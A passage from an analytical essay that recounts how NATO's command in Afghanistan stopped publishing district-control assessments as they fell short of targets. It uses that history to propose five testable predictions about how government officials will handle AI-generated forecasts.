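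That is roughly what happened to the best-known measure of the war. The NATO command's regional staffs judged whether the government or the insurgents controlled each of Afghanistan's 407 districts. In November 2017 the American commander, General John Nicholson, said the aim was for the government to control 80 percent of the population by the end of 2019. SIGAR's *Afghanistan Security Update* (2019) gives the last published figure as about 63 percent. In March 2019 the command told SIGAR that it had stopped making the assessments, which it now considered "of limited decision-making value". USAID OIG (2019) records that the command dropped a tracker of reforms in the Afghan forces in the same quarter.

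The command had a reasonable case for stopping the assessments, because they were subjective, as it had warned before, and its goal was now a negotiated peace. But it offered no replacement, and it stopped them when the figure was far below the target. Over that winter, the monthly average of enemy attacks rose 19 percent from the previous quarter.

Defense One (2025) reported that Gene Aloise, SIGAR's acting head, later said the agency's quarterly figures on districts falling to the Taliban had let readers "predict the future". This is easier to say in hindsight, since the worsening trend did not show when the government would fall. Still, readers could find a warning in the figures that was missing from officials' public statements. In April 2021, four months before the government collapsed, President Biden was still citing a trained and equipped Afghan force of more than 300,000.

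The war in Afghanistan came before this kind of AI advice, so it cannot show how leaders will treat such advice. It does show that the pattern can recur without McNamara, and that officials can drop numbers they dislike as easily as they can believe favorable ones. A president who disliked an AI system's estimates could stop asking for them, and the public might never know.

### Five predictions

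The comparison with Vietnam is useful only if it leads to claims about AI that could be proved wrong, such as the following five.

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Adding a paragraph of reasons will raise officials' trust in an AI estimate more than changing its odds from words to figures will. | An experiment that varies both finds that the figures raise trust at least as much. |
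| Staff will rerun, reword or drop AI estimates that their superiors dislike more often than ones they like. | Complete logs from several years show that staff treated both kinds alike. |
| Agencies that adopt the same model will be wrong about the same questions more often than before. | Their archived forecasts show no increase in shared errors. |
| AI systems with well-calibrated odds on ordinary questions will give too low a chance to surprise attacks. | Over a few hundred such questions, attacks happen about as often as the systems predicted. |
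| A model trained on experts' opinions of its assessments will repeat those experts' mistakes more than one trained on what later happened. | Two copies of a model, one trained each way, do equally well on cases that the experts got wrong. |

The prediction about disliked estimates has the most historical support, because officials did something similar in Saigon in 1967 and in Kabul in 2019. Testing it requires logs that include the runs staff discarded, and an agency would have to start keeping those logs before it had a reason to hide any results.

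The one about surprise attacks is the least certain, because forecasting systems have improved quickly. It will also be the slowest to test if researchers wait for wars between major powers. They could start with coups and border clashes, which governments and plotters also try to hide and which happen often enough for forecasts to be scored.
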